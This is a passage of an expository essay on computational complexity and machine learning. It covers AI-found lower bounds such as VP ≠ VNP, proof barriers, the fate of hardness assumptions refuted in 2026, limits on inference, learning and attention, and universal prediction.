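VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that polynomial-size algebraic circuits can compute. These circuits add and multiply variables and constants, and can reuse intermediate results. The determinant is in VP. VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent as one of its hardest members, so the two classes differ exactly when the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic proved the permanent needs algebraic circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a constant factor. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

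Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, because n^k is 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) outgrows k log n for any fixed k. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would pass n³ only for tables with more than 2^27 rows (about 134 million), and n^10 only for tables with more than 2^1000 rows. A designer with a particular machine therefore learns nothing from the bound about tables of ordinary size.

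The lower bound for multiplying two n × n tables is more practical because it has no hidden constant. OpenAI proved that any arithmetic method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For 1,000 × 1,000 tables, that is about 2.8 million, compared with a billion in the schoolbook method.

Neither theorem limits ordinary computers. An algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, valid for all numbers, using only arithmetic. A program that computes the permanent of a table of zeros and ones can give wrong answers for other tables, and it can also inspect single bits, compare numbers and branch. These freedoms may not help much, but nobody has proved that they don't. A bound for the permanent on ordinary circuits would be very important, since Valiant showed that even with zeros and ones the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

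Fortnow illustrates the difference between the two kinds of circuit by noting that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes an AND of ORs true. The corresponding question for a VP circuit is whether its polynomial is nonzero, which is easy to test with random numbers because a nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, remarks in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that "the good money" is on the 2.25 bound for multiplying tables holding for Boolean circuits too, and on a proof taking a long time, though he himself advises waiting 35 days.

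### What the known methods cannot prove

Complexity theorists have also proved theorems about their own methods. These "barriers" show that a whole style of argument cannot settle P versus NP.

**Relativisation** rules out arguments that only run other programs and contradict them. Suppose every program may consult an oracle, a black box that answers any question about some fixed set in a single step. The proof of the hierarchy theorem still works, because H can consult the oracle whenever the program it imitates does. An argument that works with every oracle "relativises". In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. No relativising argument can prove P ≠ NP, because it would have to hold with both oracles, and P ≠ NP is false with the first. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop.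 Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) uses this as its example of a formal barrier.

An oracle can separate the two classes. Suppose the oracle holds a hidden set of strings, and the problem is to decide whether the set contains any string of 100 bits. If someone proposes a string, one question to the oracle checks whether it is in the set. A program without a hint may have to try up to 2^100 strings. A different oracle makes the classes equal. It solves every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so finding a solution is no harder than checking one.

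**Algebrisation** rules out a more sophisticated style of proof. Around 1990, researchers found proofs that do not relativise. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) mentions the best known, which shows that a weak verifier who can question an all-powerful prover can check anything computable with polynomial memory. These proofs turn logical formulas into polynomials. "p and q" becomes p × q and "not p" becomes 1 − p, so the formula can be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1. In 2008, Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended oracles in the same way, letting programs also query a polynomial version of the oracle's answers. The known proofs by polynomials still work with these extended oracles, but P equals NP with some of these oracles and not with others, so imitation and polynomials together are not enough to settle the question.

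**Natural proofs**, the barrier that Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found in 1994, concerns circuits. A typical lower bound for circuits picks out some property of functions, shows that no function with a small circuit has it, and shows that the function of interest does. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if the property meets two further conditions:

- A reasonable share of all functions have the property.
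- Given the complete table of a function's 2^n answers, a program can check for the property in time polynomial in the size of the table.

The lower bounds known at the time for restricted circuits mostly met both conditions. Pseudorandom functions limit what such proofs can establish. A short secret key selects the function and a small circuit computes it, but no efficient test can distinguish its answers from coin tosses. A natural property would be such a test. A random table has the property reasonably often, while the table of a pseudorandom function never has it, because the function has a small circuit. If some pseudorandom functions can withstand tests that run this long, no natural proof can show that a problem needs more than polynomially many gates.

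The barrier depends on the assumption that strong pseudorandom functions exist, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Such functions exist only if one-way functions do, and one-way functions exist only if P ≠ NP. So if P ≠ NP is true, that would help explain why it is hard to prove. If P = NP, the barrier disappears, but there is then no theorem to prove. The reasoning isn't circular, because nobody uses the barrier to prove P ≠ NP. Still, anyone confident in modern cryptography should expect natural methods to fail, since a natural proof against all small circuits would also give a way to break ciphers. Razborov and Rudich also showed, without any unproven assumption, that natural proofs cannot establish exponential lower bounds for the discrete logarithm, a problem on which several ciphers rely.

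Diagonal arguments escape the natural-proofs barrier because they construct a question to defeat particular rivals instead of relying on a property that many functions share, but plain diagonal arguments relativise. This is partly why the proofs of VP ≠ VNP are interesting. Fortnow describes Anthropic's proof as splitting into two cases, one of which it handles by diagonalisation. Aaronson thinks diagonalisation should get both companies' proofs past the natural-proofs barrier, but says he cannot yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativisation.

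### Which assumptions survived 2026

Researchers have not proved strong bounds for ordinary programs, so they assume them. In the autumn of 2026, several of the standard assumptions turned out to be false and others were proved.

| Assumption | What it states | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Some problems in NP have no polynomial-time program | Open |
| One-way functions exist | Some function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs | Open |
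| Exponential time hypothesis (ETH) | 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some c > 0 | Refuted, October 2026 |
| Strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) | For every ε > 0 there is a clause length k for which k-SAT takes more than 2^((1−ε)n) steps | Refuted, October 2026 |
| 3SUM hypothesis | Deciding whether three of n whole numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps | Refuted, October 2026: n^1.9992 |
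| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | Refuted, October 2026: n^2.9995 |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Even roughly solving certain nearly solvable systems of equations is NP-hard | Proved, October 2026 |
| VP ≠ VNP | The permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits | Proved, November 2026 |

The refutations are less dramatic in practice than the table suggests. The 3SUM method, which an Anthropic model found, takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, that is only about 1.6% smaller than n², and constant factors could easily cancel the gain. OpenAI's algorithm for k-SAT takes about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps for any fixed clause length k. This refutes ETH because log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. But if the hidden constant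 were 1, the exponent would still be 0.75n for a formula with 2^64 variables, and would fall to 0.5n only at 2^256 variables. On the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use.

The refuted hypotheses all made very precise claims about how much time a problem takes. Any improvement to the exponent was enough to refute them or, in the case of ETH, an exponent that grew slightly more slowly than n. P ≠ NP is a far less precise claim. To refute it, someone would have to solve 3-SAT in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n, and the new algorithm is far slower than that.

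On 1 November, Gasarch published notes, written about two years earlier, on the evidence for these assumptions. For P ≠ NP, he cited the many failed attempts to find a fast program for satisfiability and the fact that such a program would give fast solutions to every problem in NP. He found the second reason more convincing. For 3SUM and shortest paths, he cited failed attempts and some 15 or 20 equivalent problems each, but he regretted having nothing like the Cook–Levin theorem. He still believed all three assumptions and also favoured the Unique Games Conjecture, but he now counts himself right about only one of the four.

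Fortnow had been only a little more cautious. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), he wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. That forecast held for ten years, until an AI model, rather than a computer scientist, found the algorithm.

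Failed attempts are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. They show that certain people using certain methods did not find a fast program, and they count for less once a different kind of searcher starts to look. Equivalent problems help, because a failure on any of them is a failure on all, but twenty problems that interest a few specialists are a much smaller sample than the tens of thousands tied to P versus NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH and raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP, and these adjustments seem about right.

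Gasarch suggests replacing the lost assumptions with looser ones. One could assume that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, and that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. A looser assumption can survive small improvements in algorithms, but it supports weaker conclusions. A designer who relies on the n^1.5 version can no longer claim that a program taking n² steps is nearly the best possible.

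The failure of SETH does not show that its consequences are false. SETH implied, for example, that no program can find the edit distance between two texts (the number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other) in much less than quadratic time. That may still be true, but SETH is no longer a reason to believe it. ETH likewise implied that the travelling salesman problem takes exponential time, and Fortnow notes that the new algorithm does not help solve that problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Refuting a hypothesis refutes its consequence only if the consequence also implies the hypothesis. That was the case for the problems equivalent to 3SUM, all of which now have methods faster than n².

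The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture did not remove the need for an assumption either. The conjecture concerns equations of the form x − y = b modulo a large prime p. In the version given in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026), it states that finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard even when some choice of values satisfies 99%. NP-hardness rules out an efficient program only if P ≠ NP. Results that used to depend on both conjectures now depend only on P ≠ NP. These include many limits on how closely an efficient program can approximate the best solution to a planning problem.

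One-way functions are harder to assess, because the assumption is only that at least one exists. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on one family of candidates, the lattice problems behind the newest encryption standards. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new attack for a future quantum computer, which is no immediate threat, and that the other three support the standards' security. On 5 December, Zvi (2026) reported in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency to move away from older encryption. News like this should lower confidence in particular candidates, such as multiplication, but refuting the assumption would require showing that every candidate is easy to invert.

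### How near a proof of P ≠ NP might be

Fortnow and Aaronson drew opposite conclusions from the same results. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), written two days after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson says that for the first time he feels "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The lower bound for multiplying tables impressed him most. He had never expected a proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. The same evening, OpenAI also released matching upper and lower bounds for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, with linear gates.

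On 3 December, Fortnow repeated on Computational Complexity his long-held belief that "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He thinks researchers have no good approach, and he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. He agrees that complexity theorists had long considered VP ≠ VNP a major step, but argues that its proof does not provide a technique that can handle the full power of ordinary computation.

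They disagree about whether proving P ≠ NP needs ideas that AI systems cannot produce. Recent forecasts of slow progress have been unreliable. Gasarch thought in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years from a proof, and Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years. On the other hand, Aaronson's best evidence comes from algebraic circuits, and for ordinary circuits the record is still N(log N)^η. In October, Aaronson himself noted that OpenAI's large release of results did not include a proof of P ≠ NP, or even of the far weaker statement that some problems whose solutions take exponential time to check have no polynomial-size circuits. He was sure that this was not for lack of trying.

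Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that the designer's 80% program is the best possible. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. For the clique problem, P ≠ NP would mean only that every polynomial-time program is wrong about some networks. The designer has to show that no program gets more than 80% of random networks right within a second, which requires a bound for typical inputs from a particular distribution and a particular amount of time.

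## Relying on a hardness assumption

A designer who cannot prove a lower bound can still assume that some task is hard and work out what follows. Most known limits on inference and learning come from two such assumptions. If P ≠ NP, no efficient program can reason correctly with every Bayesian network, and if one-way functions exist, there are simple rules that no efficient learner can learn.

### A formula written as a probability question

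A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. In a medical network, arrows might run from diseases to symptoms. Inference means computing the probability of one variable given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard.

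We can show this by turning a formula into a network. Take the formula used earlier for the clique problem:

(p or q or r) and (not-p or q or not-r) and (p or not-q or not-r).

We make p, q and r variables without parents, each true with probability 1/2. Each clause becomes a variable with three parents, and its table makes it true exactly when the clause is. We add a variable A that is true exactly when the first two clauses are both true, and a variable F that is true exactly when A and the third clause are both true. F is therefore true exactly when the formula is. Three of the eight ways to set p, q and r make a clause false (all false, only q false, and only p false), so the probability that F is true is 5/8.

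A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network of 899 variables, none with more than three parents. The probability of F is the fraction of the formula's 2^100 possible settings that satisfy it. This probability is above zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so a polynomial-time program for exact inference would prove P = NP.

An agent can usually make do with approximate probabilities, and some are easy to get. It can toss coins for the variables without parents, follow the tables down to F, and repeat this 10,000 times. The share of runs in which F is true will be within 0.01 of the correct probability about 95% of the time, however large the network. But if the agent observes that F is true and wants the probability of p, it has to discard every run in which F came out false. If only one setting in 2^100 satisfies the formula, it will almost certainly discard all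 10,000 runs.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can estimate conditional probabilities in every Bayesian network to within a fixed error smaller than 1/2. An error of at most 1/2 is trivial to guarantee by always answering 0.5.

To see why, suppose a program's error never exceeded 0.49. We tell it that F is true and ask for the probability of p. Three of the five satisfying settings make p true, so the right answer is 0.6 and the program may return anything from 0.11 to 1. If it returns more than 1/2, the right answer is above zero, so we can safely fix p as true. If it returns 1/2 or less, the right answer is below one, so we can safely fix p as false. Suppose it returns 0.3 and we make p false. The probability of q is now 0.5. If the program returns 0.7, we make q true. The only satisfying setting left makes r false, so the right answer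 for r is 0, the program must return 0.49 or less, and we make r false, which gives a setting that satisfies the formula. If a formula were unsatisfiable, the program's answers would be meaningless, but we would find that the final setting didn't satisfy the formula when we checked it. A formula with n variables takes n queries, so the program would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

This argument covers programs that don't toss coins. For programs that do, the premise has to be RP ≠ NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with coin tosses, always answering "no" when the correct answer is "no" and answering "yes" with probability at least 2/3 when the correct answer is "yes". Every problem in P is in RP, so RP ≠ NP implies P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists think that P = RP, which would make the two premises equivalent, but nobody has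 proved it.

### Rules that no efficient learner can find

A one-way function is hard to invert on typical inputs, not only on specially chosen ones. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator. Since a pseudorandom generator can be built from any one-way function, a pseudorandom function can be too.

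Suppose a generator G stretches 128 random bits to 256. Write G₀(s) for the left half of its output on s and G₁(s) for the right half. The function has a secret 128-bit key k. To evaluate it, we start with k and read the input bit by bit, replacing the current string s with G₀(s) for a 0 and G₁(s) for a 1. On the input 011 we arrive at G₁(G₁(G₀(k))), and the function's value is the first bit of that string. A 128-bit input takes 128 runs of G. The paths for all such inputs form a tree with 2^128 leaves, but the program computes only the path for the input it is given.

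Suppose a learner sees random inputs labelled with the function's values and must predict the label of a new input. In principle, 200 examples are enough, because almost certainly only the correct key, out of 2^128, fits them all.

An efficient learner can do no better than guess. If we filled the tree's leaves with coin tosses, no learner could be right about a new leaf more than half the time. So a learner that is right 51% of the time on the pseudorandom function can tell it apart from coin tosses. We can turn the pseudorandom function into coin tosses in 128 steps, replacing computed strings with random ones a level at a time from the top of the tree down. The learner loses its one-point advantage over these steps, so at least one step must remove at least 1/128 of it. That step changes only whether pairs of strings on one level come from G or from coin tosses. The learner must therefore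 be distinguishing G's output from coin tosses, which by definition no efficient program can do.

Assuming that particular problems such as factoring are hard, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning is also hard for much more ordinary classes of functions. An efficient method for learning small logical formulas, finite automata or shallow networks of threshold units would break well-known ciphers, even if the learner could give its answer in any form. Their assumption is stronger than the existence of some one-way function.

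Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, considers programs that assign a probability μ(x) to every n-bit string x. A program's loss on x is log 1/μ(x), essentially the loss that language models are trained to reduce. Fortnow proves that if the strings come from a pseudorandom generator, then among efficient programs that give no string too small a probability, the one with the lowest average loss must assign nearly equal probabilities to all strings.

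Assigning equal probabilities gives a loss of exactly n bits on every string, so the best program's average loss is at most n. That program's loss is easy to compute, so its average must be almost the same on truly random strings, or else the loss could be used to distinguish the generator's output from them. On truly random strings, no program can have an average loss below n, and only equal probabilities achieve exactly n. The best program must therefore assign close to equal probabilities. Given the assumption, this comes very near to a proof of bounded optimality, because a trivial program reaches the limit.

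### Trading data for computation

Learning theorists had long wanted to derive limits on learning from NP-hardness instead of cryptography, since P ≠ NP is the weaker assumption. Many of their results restrict the form of the learner's answer. For example, learning a weighted vote whose weights are all 0 or 1 is NP-hard if the learner's answer must also use only those weights, but easy if it may use others. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) allows any form of answer and limits the number of examples instead.

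The construction uses one function for each logical formula φ. The function takes a formula and a position i as input, and outputs 0 if the formula isn't φ. If it is φ, the function outputs the ith bit of a satisfying assignment of φ, written in an error-correcting code so that the whole assignment can be recovered even if some bits are wrong. If φ is unsatisfiable, the function always outputs 0. The learner's examples come from one of these functions.

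A learner with unlimited time needs only a handful of examples. A single example with output 1 reveals φ, and the learner can then search all 2^n settings of φ's n variables. With a number of examples proportional to n, the learner sees most of the coded bits and decodes the setting quickly without searching.

If a fast learner needed only m examples, we could use it to decide whether a formula φ with n variables is satisfiable. We don't know the right labels for the examples, so we run the learner on all 2^m possible labellings. If φ is satisfiable, one labelling is right, and we can decode an assignment of the variables from the learner's answer and check that it satisfies φ. For 1,000 variables and ten examples, this takes 1,024 runs. If m grows only like log n, the number of runs is polynomial and RP = NP. If m is a small fraction of n, the number of runs is exponential but still smaller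 than 2^n, so ruling out such a learner requires a stronger assumption than RP ≠ NP.

| Result of Blanc and colleagues | Premise | Premise in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With about log n examples, learning takes more than polynomial time | RP ≠ NP | Open |
| With δn examples, for some small constant δ, learning takes exponential time | 3-SAT takes exponential time even with coin tosses (randomised ETH) | Refuted |
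| For any polynomial p, some class needs about p(n) examples for fast learning, though a constant number suffices without a time limit | Some problems with solutions checkable in p(n) steps take 2^Ω(p(n)) steps to solve, even with coin tosses | Refuted |

Blanc and colleagues summarize the log n result as assuming P ≠ NP, but the formal theorem needs RP ≠ NP because learners may use randomness. The premise for the p(n) result was refuted along with ETH. Computational Complexity reported Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new satisfiability algorithm also speeds up the search for any solution checkable in T steps, on a standard model of a computer. The search takes 2^O(T(log log T)³/√log T) steps, and as T grows, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of T.

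For functions built from 3-SAT formulas, the exponential-time conclusion is also false, because a learner can read φ from one example and use the new algorithm to find the setting in less than exponential time.

A slightly weaker premise still gives most of the result. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no program can solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. The new algorithm is still slower than that. If the hypothesis also holds for programs that toss coins, the reduction of Blanc and colleagues shows that a learner with n^0.99 examples needs more than 2^(n^0.99) steps once n is large. For a million variables, n^0.99 is about 870,000, so the loss is smaller than it might appear from the table.

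The log n result also explains why some assumption is needed here. Leonard Pitt and Valiant observed in 1988 that if RP = NP, almost every class that learning theorists study has an efficient learner that needs few more examples than a learner with unlimited time. An unconditional proof that efficient learners need many more examples for one of these classes would therefore also prove RP ≠ NP. Blanc and colleagues proved the converse of Pitt and Valiant's observation.

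### What such theorems do not prove about a given program

Dagum and Luby's theorem doesn't show that a hospital's diagnosis program, running on a network of 899 variables, must ever be wrong. P ≠ NP could be true even if some program handled every network of up to a million variables in a fraction of a second and was slow only on larger ones.

Inference on the hospital's network might also be easy. When the arrows form a tree, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network. The network built from the formula is not a tree, because p, q and r each feed all three clauses. A designer who knows that inference is hard in general will often choose a simpler network, and the theorem is useful mainly as a reason to do that.

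The theorem also can't show that a program which gives good estimates for 90% of patients is bounded-optimal, just as P ≠ NP couldn't show this for the clique program that was right 80% of the time. Fortnow's theorem does show that a known program is close to the best, but only because the generator's output looks so random that the best prediction is trivial. Real patients have diseases with learnable causes, and in such cases there is usually a wide gap between the performance theorists can rule out and the performance programs achieve.

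### A bound on transformers that lost its premise

Theorems about attention show what happens to a claim when its assumption turns out to be false. Attention is the part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, that combines information from different tokens of a text. Each token has three vectors, called its query, key and value. The output for a token is a weighted average of all the values, where each value's weight grows exponentially with the inner product of the token's query and that value's key. The direct method compares every query with every key, which takes a trillion comparisons for a text of a million tokens.

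Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, asked when a program can avoid this. They studied vectors with about log n entries, where n is the number of tokens. If every entry is well below √log n, their algorithm computes attention almost exactly in nearly linear time. If entries can be as large as a constant times √log n, then, assuming SETH, no program can compute attention with very small error in n^c steps for any c below 2.

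In September 2026, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, by Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, extended the bound to much larger errors. When all values lie between 0 and 1, a program that always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2. They proved that, under SETH, no program with a smaller guaranteed error runs in truly subquadratic time. They wrote that an efficient algorithm with even a coarse guarantee "does not exist", and stated in the next sentence that this assumes SETH. SETH was refuted the following month.

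Proofs of quadratic lower bounds from SETH usually use the orthogonal vectors problem. We split the n variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) settings. For each setting, we write a string with one bit per clause, using 0 if the setting makes that clause true and 1 if not. Two strings from different halves are orthogonal if they never have a 1 in the same place, which means that their settings together satisfy the formula. If a program could find an orthogonal pair among N strings in N^1.9 steps, it could decide satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which would contradict SETH. In 2018, Aviad Rubinstein used SETH to show that finding even an approximately closest pair of strings takes nearly quadratic time. Alman and Song then encoded the distances between strings in the attention weights, so that a fast algorithm for attention could be used to find close pairs quickly.

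All these reductions turn a fast program for attention into a fast program for satisfiability, not the reverse. The refutation of SETH therefore removed the support for the quadratic bound without disproving it, as with edit distance.

The bounds on attention can probably rest directly on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, rather than on an assumption that implies it. The conjecture states that finding an orthogonal pair takes nearly quadratic time, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) notes that it is still open. *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors* (2018) shows that either both this problem and the approximate closest-pair problem have truly subquadratic programs or neither does. Someone would still have to check the details, because the equivalence allows points with far more than log n coordinates. Some related bounds already rely on the conjecture.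 *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) cites a quadratic bound derived from it for vectors whose dimension grows faster than log n.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which was enough to recover most of the learning result, does not imply a quadratic bound here. A program that found orthogonal pairs in N^1.5 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.75n) steps, which the hypothesis permits. A quadratic bound needs a premise as precise as the bound, and such premises held up poorly in 2026. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is weaker than SETH and, unlike SETH, still stands. But the evidence for it, much like the evidence for the 3SUM hypothesis, is mostly failed attempts to disprove it and its equivalence to other problems.

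The algorithms in this literature do not depend on SETH. Alman and Song's fast method works when entries are small, but Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues find in *Support Basis* that real models rarely keep their entries that small. Huang and Chen give an algorithm without that restriction for vectors of any fixed length d. It takes nearly linear time for d = 2 or 3, and about n^(4/3) steps for d = 4 or 5. For d = 128, a common size in practice, the exponent is about 1.97. With a million tokens, that is about 1.5 times faster than quadratic time, a saving that the hidden factors would easily cancel.

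None of these results determines how fast a program could process ordinary text. The lower bounds concern the worst possible inputs, and Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge that fast approximations can work well on typical ones.

### A conjecture made for alignment

Some AI alignment researchers need statements that no standard assumption is known to imply, so they propose their own conjectures. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed the no-coincidence conjecture, which concerns whether surprising behaviour in a neural network always has a checkable explanation.

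In one version, a network takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers. Call an input bad if all n numbers are negative. With random weights, each number is negative about half the time, so roughly one input in 2^n is bad. For n = 10 there are about a million inputs, and about a thousand should be bad. If the outputs behaved like independent coin tosses, the chance of no bad inputs would be about 10^-445, so a network with none presumably has some structure that prevents them.

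Christiano conjectures that this structure can always be pointed out. Specifically, he conjectures that some polynomial-time checker accepts at least one short certificate for each network without bad inputs, but accepts none for about 99% of random networks. The checker may be wrong about a few random networks, so a certificate is strong evidence but not proof.

To certify that a network has a bad input, one can just show the input. Certifying that it has none is much harder, since the obvious method is to try all 2^(2n) inputs. If P equalled NP, a program could quickly decide from the weights alone whether a bad input exists, and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove P ≠ NP. Proving it would require a checker that handles every possible reason a network might have no bad inputs, and nobody knows how to build one. Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture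 because he suspects that a network might have no bad inputs for some totally inscrutable reason.

Hardness assumptions state that efficient programs cannot do something, whereas this conjecture states that they can. But a safety argument that relied on it would be just as conditional as a bound derived from P ≠ NP.

### Questions to ask of a conditional claim

The table applies six questions to the theorem that no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function better than by guessing.

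| Question | Answer for the pseudorandom function |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the premise, and is it still open? | One-way functions exist. Open in December 2026 |
| Which programs does the theorem cover? | All polynomial-time learners, whatever form their answers take |
| Are the hard inputs typical or specially chosen? | Typical: the key and the examples are random |
| Does a known program reach the limit? | Yes, guessing at even odds |
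| If the premise is false, is the conclusion false too? | Yes, since pseudorandom functions exist only if one-way functions do |
| Does the theorem apply at the size in use? | Only with a further assumption about the particular generator |

The last answer matters most to someone with an actual machine. Suppose a learner sees a million examples with 128-bit inputs and predicts 51% of new labels correctly. The level-by-level argument spreads its advantage of 0.01 over 128 levels and up to about a million pairs of strings on each level, so the resulting test recognises the generator's output with an advantage of only about 0.01/(128 × 1,000,000), or 8 × 10^-11. To rule out this learner, the designer has to assume that no program with a similar running time can recognise this particular generator's output with even that small an advantage. The existence of one-way functions doesn't imply this,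 because it only guarantees that such advantages become negligible for some generator as its keys grow longer.

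## Proving results that hold whether or not one-way functions exist

A theorem needs no hardness assumption if it covers both the case where one-way functions exist and the case where they don't. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) stated such a theorem about prediction in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*. If one-way functions exist, efficient programs can generate sequences that no efficient program can predict. If they don't exist, one efficient program can predict almost any efficiently generated sequence nearly as well as someone who knows its source, an ability they called universal extrapolation.

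The first half follows from the hardness of learning pseudorandom functions. The second half builds on a predictor that nobody can run.

### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict a sequence from an unknown source. We take a universal machine, which can run any program, and feed it coin tosses as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. After x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1.

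A given program of d bits has probability 2^-d, so M gives more weight to sequences with short programs. Suppose we have seen 01 fifty times in a row. If "repeat 01 forever" takes 20 bits to write and "repeat 01 fifty times, then print only ones" takes 35, the first program has 2^15 = 32,768 times the weight of the second, and the predictor assigns a high probability to 0 as the next bit.

If the source is a deterministic program of d bits, someone who always bets on the bit with more weight makes at most d mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but the true program's weight of 2^-d is never eliminated.

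For a source that tosses coins, M gives every sequence at least 2^-d times the probability that the source gives it. Under the logarithmic loss from Fortnow's theorem, the predictor therefore loses at most d bits more in total than someone who knows the source, however long the sequence. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that this total excess splits into errors on single predictions. If d = 1,000 and the sequence has 100,000 symbols, the average excess is at most 0.01 bits per symbol.

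No method can predict every conceivable sequence well. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), the crucial idea behind calling Solomonoff's predictor M "universal" is the restriction to computable sources. M itself is not computable. Impagliazzo and Levin point out that a version limited to S bits of memory is computable but may take 2^S steps.

They therefore limited the universal machine to t steps. Let Q be the distribution of its output when it runs on coin tosses. Drawing a sample from Q is easy, since we just toss the coins and run the machine. Predicting what comes after a given x is much harder, because almost no run will produce output that begins with x. The same difficulty arose with the Bayesian network, where an agent that had observed F had to discard nearly all its runs.

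### Recovering the coin tosses

An inverter for one-way functions removes this difficulty. For example, a generator might have a seed of three bits, a, b and c. Its first three output bits are "a or b", "b or c" and "a or c", and its fourth is 1 if an odd number of the seed bits are 1.

| Seed | Output | Begins with 111? |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0000 | No |
| 001 | 0111 | No |
| 010 | 1101 | No |
| 011 | 1110 | Yes |
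| 100 | 1011 | No |
| 101 | 1110 | Yes |
| 110 | 1110 | Yes |
| 111 | 1111 | Yes |

Suppose we have seen 111 and want to predict the fourth bit. Four seeds fit, and three of them continue with 0, so the correct probability of a 0 is 3/4. The prediction takes two steps:

1. Pick one of the seeds that fit the data, each with equal probability.
2. Run the generator forward from that seed and read off the next bit.

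The result is a 0 exactly three times in four. We can estimate the probability itself by repeating the two steps many times.

With a 256-bit seed, nobody can list all the seeds that fit. But the first part of the output is easy to compute from the seed, so if there are no one-way functions, an efficient program called an inverter can usually find a seed that fits. The prediction also depends on which fitting seed it finds. In the example, an inverter that always returned 111 would always predict a 1, which is right only a quarter of the time. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that an efficient program could then also pick a fitting seed at random, giving each one a nearly equal chance. Roughly speaking, the program adds random conditions that only about one of the fitting seeds will meet, and uses the inverter to find a seed that meets them.

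So far, the predictor has to know the generator. We can remove this requirement by using the universal machine as the generator. Its coin tosses contain both a program and that program's own random bits, so recovering them means guessing the source and its hidden state together. Solomonoff's argument still works if t is large enough for the machine to run the true source. The coin tosses contain the source's program with probability 2^-d, so the predictor's total excess loss is again at most about d bits.

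Impagliazzo and Levin only sketched this and left the proofs for a final version of the paper. Hirahara and Nanashima published what they call the first written proof 33 years later, in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

### Compression is the same problem

Predicting a sequence well is closely related to compressing it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. K is not computable, but it has a time-bounded version, Kᵗ(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. A million pseudorandom bits made from a 256-bit seed have a small Kᵗ, since the seed and the generator's code are enough to reproduce them.

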